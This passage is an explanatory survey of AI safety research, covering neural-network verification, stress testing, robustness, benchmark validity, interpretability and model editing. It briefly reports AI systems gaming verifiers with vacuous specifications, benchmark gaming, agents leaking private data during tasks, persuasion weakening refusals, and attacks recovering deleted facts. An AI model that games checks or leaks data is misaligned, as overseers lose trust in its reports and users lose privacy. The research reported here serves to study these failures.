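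Most of a network is easy to check because it consists of sums and multiplications by fixed numbers. The hard part is its ReLU units, which compute max(0, x). Each unit leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into 0, so it acts as one of two linear functions. A solver can "split" the unit by checking the two cases separately.

Take a tiny network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), and suppose we want to prove that its output never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 2. The quickest method tracks the range of each unit on its own. The first unit's output is between 0 and 2, and the second's is between 0 and 1, so the difference can't be more than 2 − 0 = 2. That bound is true but too loose to prove the property. It combines the first unit's output at x = 2 with the second unit's output when x is 1 or less, and x can't be both. Splitting the second unit removes the problem:

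- If x is at most 1, the second unit outputs 0. The network's output is then x, which is at most 1.
- If x is at least 1, the second unit outputs x − 1. The network's output is then x − (x − 1), which is exactly 1.

That completes the proof. The first unit doesn't need a split, because x is never negative in this range.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, so splitting all of them would produce 2^300 cases, too many to check. Reluplex avoids most splits by temporarily allowing a mismatch between a unit's input and output, then repairing it. It splits a unit only if five repairs haven't resolved the mismatch. Each split narrows the range of other units, and often only about a tenth of the units had to be split. Reluplex solved each of eight simple test problems in less than two minutes, while two leading general-purpose SMT solvers solved none within four hours.

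The realistic properties took much longer:

| Property | Networks | Result | Time for the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| With an intruder straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
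| With a nearby intruder approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer | |
| With a large vertical separation after a "weak left" advisory, the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

The refutation was also useful because it gave an exact input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so the time needed to solve it probably grows exponentially in the worst case, whichever solver is used.

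Reluplex rounded its numbers to save time, so an error in one of its proofs was unlikely but possible. Its successor, Marabou, can produce a certificate that a separate program checks. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu questions. Researchers have also used Marabou to find states in which a navigation network would make a robot drive in circles forever, and some of those loops occurred with the real robot.

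The original ACAS Xu questions are now easy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs each settled all 186, proving 139 and refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. One of the three, Vibecheck, is "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote much of its code. Marabou did not take part.

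### The limits of scale

The competition includes an image network with 138 million parameters, but each question about it is only whether small changes to the pixels of one picture can change its label. Memory is one obstacle to larger proofs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that a single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. Dividing the weights between two processors reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 percent in their tests.

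Language models pose a harder problem because their inputs are texts rather than a handful of measurements. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces has about 10^47 possible ten-piece inputs. A proof therefore has to cover a structured set of texts at once, and existing proofs cover only parts of a model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds for attention, the step in which a language model weighs earlier words, in the first two layers of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The competition's safeNLP benchmark checks a small classifier instead of a language model. The classifier takes in 30 numbers summarizing a sentence, and 662 of the benchmark's 1,080 properties turned out to be false.

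### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows only that a system meets its specification, the statement of what the system must do. The ACAS Xu properties cover one advisory at a time, but an aircraft follows a series of them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, added the aircraft's motion to the analysis of the same early networks. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flew straight. Within a minute, their program found cases in which the two aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other. In one case, the unmanned aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network turned it back.

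So the earlier proofs were correct, but the properties they established were not enough to ensure that the system avoids collisions. Bak and Tran could guarantee safety only for a version of the system that rounds its measurements, and only at restricted speeds, such as 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second for the unmanned aircraft.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Barrett co-wrote with Bengio and many others, responds to this problem with a framework that requires a safety specification, a "world model" that describes how the system affects its surroundings, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in that model. The world model should include every effect that matters to the specification, but it can leave out the rest. It should also err on the side of caution. Developers who are unsure which specification or model is right can use several, or assign each a probability.

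Bak and Tran's analysis has this structure, with equations of motion as the world model, and the added model exposed the failure. The framework also makes assumptions explicit so that critics can examine them, but it cannot ensure that people think of every relevant effect. It works best where physics supplies the model, and nobody has equations for how a million users will respond to a chatbot's advice.

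Software is a better candidate, because a programmer can often state exactly what a piece of code should do. Barrett's group has combined language models with verifiers to check code. In *Clover* (2023), Sun, Sheng, Padon and Barrett had a model generate code, a formal specification and an English description, then checked whether the three agreed. On textbook-level programs, the method accepted up to 87 percent of correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. The group's *VeriStruct* (2025) moved from single functions to whole data structures, which store and organize a program's information, and verified 128 of 129 functions in eleven Rust modules.

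The specification is still the weak point. An AI system can satisfy a verifier by writing a specification that requires almost nothing, and some verification languages let a programmer mark code for the verifier to skip. The title of *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes such results. People who rely on AI-written proofs can let the machine handle the proof, but they still have to read the specification to know what was proved.

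### Searching for likely failures

When developers can't prove that a system is safe, they run simulations, but random ones are a poor way to find rare failures. Bak and Tran tested the ACAS Xu networks on batches of 1.5 million random encounters. On average, a batch contained 17 near-collisions between aircraft at the same altitude but only 0.07 between aircraft at different altitudes, so most batches would have missed the second kind.

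Kochenderfer's group developed adaptive stress testing, which deliberately searches for failures. It treats the simulator as a black box and trains a second program to control the disturbances, such as sensor errors or the movements of another aircraft. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes how, at each step, the simulator returns the probability of the disturbance and whether the system has failed. The second program earns a reward for causing a failure, and a larger one if the events that caused it were more probable. If a crash can result from one gust with a 1 in 100 chance or from three independent gusts with a 1 in 10 chance each, the search should favor the single gust, because the three together have only a 1 in 1,000 chance.

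The preference for likely failures matters because almost any system fails if enough goes wrong at once, and engineers learn little from such cases. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used the method on a prototype of ACAS X and found several types of near-collision, which were reported to the system's developers. It also searched for encounters in which ACAS X did worse than TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace. The results became part of the case for certifying ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to self-driving cars, and showed that deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by the earlier search method.

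But the search can also find no failures when some exist. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, explain that a program rewarded for likely events may learn to produce only ordinary traffic. Designers usually prevent this with hints, such as a reward for bringing a car closer to a pedestrian. They instead used an algorithm built for problems with rare rewards, and it found failures without hints where other methods found none.

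*Algorithms for Validation*, the textbook by Kochenderfer, Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and Robert Moss, separates three tasks that people often confuse: finding failures, estimating how often they happen, and proving that they cannot happen. Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding failures. Any failure it finds is real in the simulator, but finding none does not prove that none exist.

To estimate a failure rate, a tester must either choose runs at random or correct for how they were chosen. If 1.5 million independent random runs produce no failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 2 in a million. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in a billion would take about 3 billion runs without a failure. These rates are for the simulator, so they apply to the real world only as far as the simulator resembles it.

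### Judging a new policy from old records

Brunskill studies off-policy evaluation, which uses records of what an older policy did to estimate how well a new one would do. Hospitals and schools have such records, but they usually have no accurate simulator, and they can't try out a bad policy on people just to measure how bad it is.

The basic method is importance weighting. Suppose a clinic chose treatment A 80 percent of the time and treatment B 20 percent of the time, and a new policy would reverse those numbers. Treatment B is underrepresented in the records relative to the new policy, so each B counts 0.8/0.2 = 4 times, while each A counts as a quarter. For a patient who received several treatments in a row, the weights for each treatment are multiplied together. The estimate for the new policy is the average of each patient's outcome multiplied by that patient's weight.

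This gives the right answer on average, provided that the old policy's probabilities are known and that the old policy sometimes chose everything the new one would choose. But any single estimate can be far off. A patient who received B three times in a row is counted 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times, and one who received it ten times in a row is counted more than a million times. Under the old policy, only 1 patient in 125 received three Bs in a row, although more than half would under the new one. In a study of 100 patients, there is a 45 percent chance that nobody received that sequence, and the estimate would contain no information about the most common course of treatment. If one patient received it, that person's outcome would dominate the result.

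One remedy is to combine importance weighting with a predictive model, whose estimates vary less but may be consistently too high or too low. Thomas and Brunskill proposed a way to do this in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016). *OPERA* (2024), from Brunskill's group, extends the idea to any collection of estimators. It repeatedly resamples the data to estimate each one's likely error, then weights them to keep the combined error small, though no such method can recover information missing from the data.

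### Safety constraints with stated confidence

In *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, published in *Science* in 2019, Philip Thomas, Brunskill and four colleagues made uncertainty part of training itself. The user writes a function g that is positive when a system behaves unacceptably, and chooses a tolerated risk δ, such as 5 percent. The algorithm must then satisfy

P(g(trained system) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

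The algorithm does this by dividing the data in two. It uses the first part to choose a promising system and the second to calculate a cautious upper limit on g. If that limit is above zero, the algorithm returns "no solution found", whereas ordinary training always returns a system, even when the evidence is weak.

The team tested the approach on the records of 43,303 students at a Brazilian university, predicting their later grades from entrance exams. Standard methods tended to overestimate men's grades and underestimate women's. The new algorithms kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within a small limit the researchers had set, but their predictions were somewhat less accurate. In a second experiment, an algorithm adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with diabetes. It changed the treatment only when the data gave enough confidence that the change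 would not make dangerously low blood sugar more common.

The guarantee's most important assumption is that future cases come from the same population as the records. The user must also express the unwanted behavior as a formula, which is the specification problem again. Some versions of the algorithm calculate their limits with a standard approximation that can fail in small samples, while the strict versions need more data and return no solution more often. The insulin result comes from a simulator, so it is evidence that the algorithm works as designed, but only weak evidence of how well it would work for patients.

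### When the world differs from the data

The future often differs from the records, and an average score can hide how much worse a model will then perform. Suppose a model makes errors on 2 percent of cases in a group that accounts for 90 percent of the data, and on 30 percent of the rest. Its overall error rate is only 4.8 percent, but it could be much higher where the model is used if the smaller group is more common there.

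Sagawa, Koh, Hashimoto and Liang addressed this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020). Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples. Group robust optimization minimizes the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimize over models: max over groups g of (average loss in g)

In the example above, it would select a model with error rates of 5 and 12 percent, even though the overall error rate would rise to 5.7 percent.

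At first, group robust optimization barely helped large networks. These can memorize their training examples, so the training loss falls to nearly zero in every group and there is no worst group left to improve. The researchers had to limit memorization by penalizing large weights or stopping training early. One test used pictures of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background usually matched the bird. Ordinary training got 97.3 percent right overall but only 60 percent in the worst group. Group robust optimization with a strong penalty on large weights got 96.6 percent overall and 84.6 percent in the worst group. To use the method, developers must know in advance which groups matter and label the training examples accordingly.

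Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, including Finn and Liang, assembled ten examples of real shifts in data in *WILDS* (2021), including photographs from wildlife cameras in new places and satellite images from later years. In one task, a network learned to recognize tumors in tissue slides from three hospitals. Its accuracy was 93.2 percent on parts of those slides not used in training, and 70.3 percent on slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Group robust optimization did no better on the new hospital's slides, with 68.4 percent accuracy, and across the benchmark the existing methods for handling shift rarely beat ordinary training. A method that protects known groups evidently offers much less protection when the system is used in a place missing from the data.

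A network already trained on a broad collection of images usually performs better on shifted data, but the way developers adapt it can undo some of that advantage. In *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan, Jones, Ma and Liang compared fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network for a new task, with training only its last layer. Over ten datasets, fine-tuning was on average 2 percentage points more accurate on data like the training examples but 7 points less accurate on shifted data.

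They proved their explanation for a simplified network. The last layer starts with random weights, and while it is still wrong, training also changes the earlier layers to compensate. Those changes suit the new training examples but leave the network's responses to other kinds of input mostly unchanged, so its responses to the two kinds of input no longer fit together. The remedy is to train the last layer first and then fine-tune the whole network. This was 10 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on shifted data and 1 point more accurate on familiar data.

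Koyejo's group, which also studies the validity of other benchmarks, has questioned whether the usual tests of robustness measure it correctly. Many methods aim to stop a model from relying on shortcuts, such as recognizing a waterbird by the water behind it. Salaudeen, Chiou, Weng and Koyejo argued in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that a fair test must change the data in a way that makes the shortcut harmful, so that relying on it raises accuracy on familiar data but lowers it on the changed data. On most popular benchmarks, the two accuracies rise together because the shortcuts still work after the change. This may partly explain why ordinary training has seemed hard to beat.

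## Measuring language models and finding out how they work

Researchers judge language models mostly by benchmarks rather than proofs, because harmful answers are hard to specify. Liang has built some of the best-known ones, and Koyejo has shown how benchmarks can mislead. Potts and Goodman study the computations inside a model, which could explain its answers.

### The same tests for every model

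In 2022 each developer chose which tests to report, so two models often had few scores in common. Liang and his colleagues at CRFM addressed this with HELM, described in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). HELM is a grid with scenarios on one side and metrics on the other. A scenario is a task in a particular subject area and language, such as answering questions about English news articles.

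There are seven kinds of metric. The simplest are accuracy, toxicity and efficiency. Calibration measures whether the answers a model gives a 70 percent probability are right about 70 percent of the time. Robustness measures whether typing errors change the answers, and fairness includes whether a different dialect changes them. Bias covers stereotypes and how unevenly the model mentions different groups.

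The team tested 30 models under the same conditions. Earlier evaluations had tested each model on an average of 17.9 percent of HELM's core scenarios, and HELM raised this to 96 percent. The team also measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs of core scenario and metric.

These figures are now out of date, and HELM has become a family of leaderboards. *VHELM* (2024) covers models that accept images, and HELM Safety (2024) combines several tests of harmful behavior. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) added five tasks with inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

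HELM is public, so anyone can check its results, but developers can also train on its test questions. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes small, outdated models that reached top rankings on a short version of HELM after training on its public answers but were of little use for anything else.

### What companies disclose

Tests reveal little about how a company built a model or what happens after its release. Liang's center therefore also publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives a company one point for each of 100 items it discloses. The items cover the resources that went into the model (data, labor and computing power), the model itself, and its distribution and use. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the team gathered public information and let companies contest their scores. For *The 2024 Foundation Model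 Transparency Index* (2024), it asked companies to submit reports, in which several disclosed new information.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12–54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33–85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 14–95 |

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored highest, and xAI and Midjourney tied for lowest. The average score fell, but the team had revised the items and added companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the fall does not mean that every company became more secretive.

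Companies earn points on the index for disclosing their practices, regardless of how good those practices are. A company that describes a weak safety test can therefore earn a point that a company with a strong but undisclosed test would miss. The index also relies heavily on companies' own statements, which outsiders often can't check.

Independent testers could check some of them, but companies' terms of service may forbid the necessary tests. Liang and five co-authors reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers, who risked losing their accounts or being sued. Their *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Stanford HAI, 2025) called for a "safe harbor", a commitment not to punish people who test a system in good faith, like the existing protections for researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software.

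Companies have since given selected evaluators more access. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding this work, amid doubts about the evaluators' independence. But access by invitation doesn't protect researchers the company didn't choose, as the safe harbor was meant to do.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), whose co-authors include Liang and Hashimoto, calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend in smaller models. If dangerous abilities can appear this way, tests on small models are a poor guide to large ones.

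Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Koyejo disagreed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that many of the jumps came from the metric. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(whole answer is right) = p^5

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the score rises from 0.03 to 0.17, and as p rises to 0.9, the score reaches 0.59. The model improved equally in both steps, but its score rises much more in the second. The average number of wrong tokens would fall steadily, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

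They tested this in three ways. First, they scored GPT-3 models on arithmetic by counting wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, and the jumps largely disappeared. With enough test questions, even the small models showed some ability. Second, they found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. Third, they produced apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a similarly strict metric.

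This is strong evidence that a metric can create a jump, but it doesn't show that every jump is an artifact. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, reports that smoother metrics remove some jumps but leave others. In some experiments, training runs that differ only in their random starting point fall into two groups, only one of which acquires the ability. Other researchers found that, even under smooth metrics, performance on some tasks stays near chance until the model's average error in predicting text falls below a threshold. Sometimes the strict metric is the one that matters, since a program with one wrong character may not run.

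Koyejo's group later found that smoother metrics don't make abilities easy to predict either. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests. On one science test, the probability that models assigned to the correct answer, among all possible continuations, closely tracked the computing power used in training for about 90 percent of questions. The share fell to about 40 percent when the researchers compared the correct answer only with the other choices, and scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the link further.

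Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because of the wrong choices. A model that gives the correct choice a probability of 0.2 gets the question right if the most probable wrong choice has 0.1, but not if it has 0.25. To forecast a score, researchers would have to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong choices change, as well as the probability of the correct one.

### Faulty questions and misleading names

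A score is also unreliable if the questions are flawed. In one benchmark, the expected answer to a question was "$5" and the grading program rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00", according to Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025). *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Koyejo's group, offers a way to find such questions without reading thousands of them. If a benchmark measures one ability, models that do well overall should usually do better on each question too. A question that strong models miss and weak ones get right may therefore be flawed.

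The researchers used three statistics based on this idea to choose questions for experts to review. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84 percent of the flagged questions were faulty. The method can miss faulty questions, and it can flag a good one that requires a different skill from the rest. Corrections can matter a lot when the leading models have similar scores. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after reviewers fixed the test. About 5 percent of GSM8K's questions were invalid, a figure that HAI's article wrongly presents as a share of all benchmarks.

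A benchmark without errors may still measure something other than what its name suggests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues, including Koyejo, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Two tests of the same thing should rank models similarly, and tests of different things should agree less.

Safety benchmarks often failed the first requirement. Tests labeled as measuring bias, refusal of harmful requests, or detection of unsafe text often agreed only weakly with other tests that had the same label. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, since tests of "reasoning" agreed with tests of "knowledge" about as well as tests within each group agreed with one another. Whether an AI judge graded the answers predicted how well two tests agreed better than whether the tests covered the same subject.

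One question in BBQ, a widely used bias test, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. A rising BBQ score may therefore reflect better reasoning and no reduction in bias, yet BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report for a new model.

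The safety tests could agree only weakly and still be good, because "bias" may cover several separate things, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge, and a good test of one need not agree with a good test of another. By contrast, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, describe safety benchmarks as heavily correlated and often duplicating one another. They also found much repetition within benchmarks. For several of the eight they studied, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's full score. The choice of benchmarks and models probably explains part of the difference.

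Koyejo and Truong have also tried to separate the causes behind a single safety score. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests in ten languages to 61 configurations of a smaller number of models. Their statistical model estimates how safe each configuration is, how hard each request is to refuse, how much harder a language makes refusal in general, and how much harder it makes refusing that particular request. Twenty-two configurations were least safe in English, although researchers had expected models to be least safe in languages with little training data. The 22 included all 16 versions of Grok, so the result has more to do with certain developers than with languages. A few bad translations also made particular requests look unusually hard to refuse.

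In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks and found weaknesses similar to those in the benchmarks that Koyejo's group examined. In *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), Salaudeen, Reuel, Wang and Koyejo advise policymakers to compare what a developer claims with what it tested. Their example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that companies cite as evidence of general reasoning ability.

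### Knowing a rule and following it

Most of these benchmarks score answers to questions, but an agent also acts. *PrivacyLens* (2024), by Yijia Shao, Tianshi Li, Yang and others, studies the difference between answering and acting. It turns each of a set of rules about who may share what information with whom into a short story, and then into a simulated task with tools such as email and a calendar.

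Suppose an assistant has seen a medical appointment in a user's calendar, and the user asks it to tell a coworker when the user is free to meet. The researchers ask the assistant directly whether mentioning the appointment would be acceptable. Separately, they have the assistant write the message and check whether the message mentions the appointment.

Models usually answered direct questions about privacy well but still leaked private information when they carried out tasks. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked it in about 26 percent of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39 percent. Those models are old and the tasks were simulated, so the rates don't describe current agents. The gap still matters because a company that only questions its model about privacy could miss it. Yang has also co-written research showing that ordinary persuasion can weaken a model's refusals.

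### Simulated people

Bernstein uses language models to imitate people, which raises the question of how accurately they do so. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Bernstein, Liang and colleagues put 25 characters in a small virtual town. Each character kept a written log of what it observed and retrieved recent, important or relevant entries to decide what to do. It also periodically drew broader conclusions from the log. When the researchers gave one character the idea of a Valentine's Day party, it invited others, who spread the news, and five of the twelve invited characters came. Human judges found the full system more believable than versions without parts of the memory, but believable behavior may differ from what real people would do.

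In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), the group tested how accurately a language model could simulate real people. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and the researchers gave each transcript to a language model that played that person. The participants also completed the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, and repeated it two weeks later.

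People don't always answer the same way twice, so the researchers divided each agent's accuracy by the consistency of the person it simulated. The agents correctly predicted about 69 percent of answers, and the people repeated about 81 percent of their own, which gives a score of 0.85. Agents given only demographic details scored 0.71, so the interviews helped considerably, though less in economic games, where agents had to predict how people would share or risk money.

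The researchers warn that people could rely on simulations where they are inaccurate, that an agent could reveal private information from an interview, and that someone could make an agent say things the person it simulates never would. They therefore propose open access to group results but restricted access to individual agents. This protects their participants, but a company that conducts its own interviews does not have to follow the same rules.

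### Testing an explanation of a network

A benchmark records what a model does but not how. Researchers usually look for information inside a network by training a small program, called a probe, to read it from the network's internal state. A probe can succeed even if the network never uses that information. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Atticus Geiger, Hanson Lu, Thomas Icard and Potts proposed a stricter test, which checks whether internal states of the network play the same causal roles as the variables of a simpler, readable algorithm. Goodman has since worked with them on this approach, called causal abstraction.

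Take a network that adds three numbers. One possible algorithm adds the first two to get a subtotal S, then adds the third. To test whether the network works this way, researchers choose an internal state that might hold S and perform an interchange intervention:

1. They run the network on 1, 2 and 3. It outputs 6, and S should be 3.
2. They run it on 4, 5 and 6. It outputs 15, and S should be 9.
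3. They repeat the first run but replace the chosen state with its value from the second run.

If the state holds S, the network should now add 9 and 3 and output 12. An output of 6 would suggest that the state doesn't affect the answer, and an output of 15 would suggest that it also carries the third number. Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's.

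The difficulty is finding the right state, because networks often spread one variable across many units. Geiger, Goodman and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, which treats the state as a point in a space with many dimensions and looks for a few directions in that space that carry the variable. If h is the state in the first run, h′ is the state in the second, and R is a matrix that reads off those directions, the altered state is

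h + Rᵀ(Rh′ − Rh)

This replaces only the part of the state along the chosen directions. The search adjusts R until the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied a version of this method to Alpaca, the model from Hashimoto's group, on the task of determining whether a price fell between two limits. They found states that matched two simple variables, whether the price was above the lower limit and whether it was below the upper one. The result held for new inputs and instructions, which makes it more convincing, but the task is much simpler than what people ask of chatbots.

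### Can the search find what isn't there?

Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued in a 2023 paper that such searches can produce an illusion. One direction may vary with the information but have no effect on the output, while another could affect the output but normally stays constant. A search may choose a combination of the two. Copying the state along this combination carries the information into the inactive direction and changes the output as predicted, although the network doesn't normally compute its answer that way.

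Wu, Geiger, Potts, Goodman and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion was too broad. By their account, it can cover even explanations that everyone would accept, because networks naturally spread information over directions with and without a direct effect. The reply shows that meeting the definition isn't enough to reject an explanation, but a particular search may still have found a route the network doesn't use.

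Denis Sutter and colleagues raised a more general objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). They proved that, under mild assumptions, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm if researchers may use any mapping between the network's states and the algorithm's variables, however complicated. In one experiment, language models with random weights matched an algorithm perfectly even though they couldn't do its task, so the match came from the mapping.

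Distributed alignment search avoids this extreme by allowing only straight directions, but it may therefore miss variables that a network stores in a more complicated form. Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Icard argued in 2025 that researchers should judge such explanations by how well they generalize and predict. This standard is sensible because a mapping that merely encodes the right answers should fail on new kinds of input. A high score on the original inputs is therefore weak evidence.

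### Steering and editing models

If a few directions control a behavior, developers might change it without retraining the whole model. Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, including Manning and Potts, developed this idea in *ReFT* (2024), short for representation fine-tuning. It leaves the model's weights alone and learns a small change to its internal states:

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

This is the earlier formula, except that Wh + b, a value learned in training, replaces the value copied from another run. ReFT trained 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA, a popular lightweight fine-tuning method, and often matched or beat it, but did worse on arithmetic.

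The same group then compared ways of steering models in *AxBench* (2025). The task was to make two of Google's Gemma models include a given concept in their answers while still following instructions and writing fluently. An AI judge scored the results from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89 on average, compared with 0.54 for a one-direction version of ReFT and 0.17 for sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's internal state into many separate features. Sparse autoencoders, in which several AI companies had invested heavily, also did worse than simple methods at detecting concepts.

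So a feature that looks meaningful to a person may be a poor way to control a model. The study covered two fairly small models and one kind of steering, and sparse autoencoders may still be useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. Prompting also has a weakness as a safety measure, because a user can counteract it with another prompt.

Finn and Manning worked with Eric Mitchell on correcting individual facts in language models. Their MEND method (2021) trains small helper networks to turn one corrected answer into a precise change to the model's weights. The change should also correct the model's answers to rewordings of the question, without affecting unrelated answers. MEND worked less well with many corrections at once, so in 2022 they introduced SERAC, which stores corrections outside the model. A classifier checks whether a question concerns one of them and, if so, sends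 the question to a second model that can use the correction.

Editing one fact in a language model often fails to update other facts that depend on it. In *MQuAKE* (2023), Zexuan Zhong, Wu, Manning, Potts and Danqi Chen changed facts such as who Britain's prime minister is, then asked questions that depended on them, such as who the prime minister's spouse is. Edited models usually repeated the new fact but often got the follow-up questions wrong. Deleting information is also difficult. Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal found in 2023 that their attacks could recover supposedly deleted facts from an edited model as much as 38 percent of the time, so a developer who edits out dangerous knowledge can't assume that it is gone.
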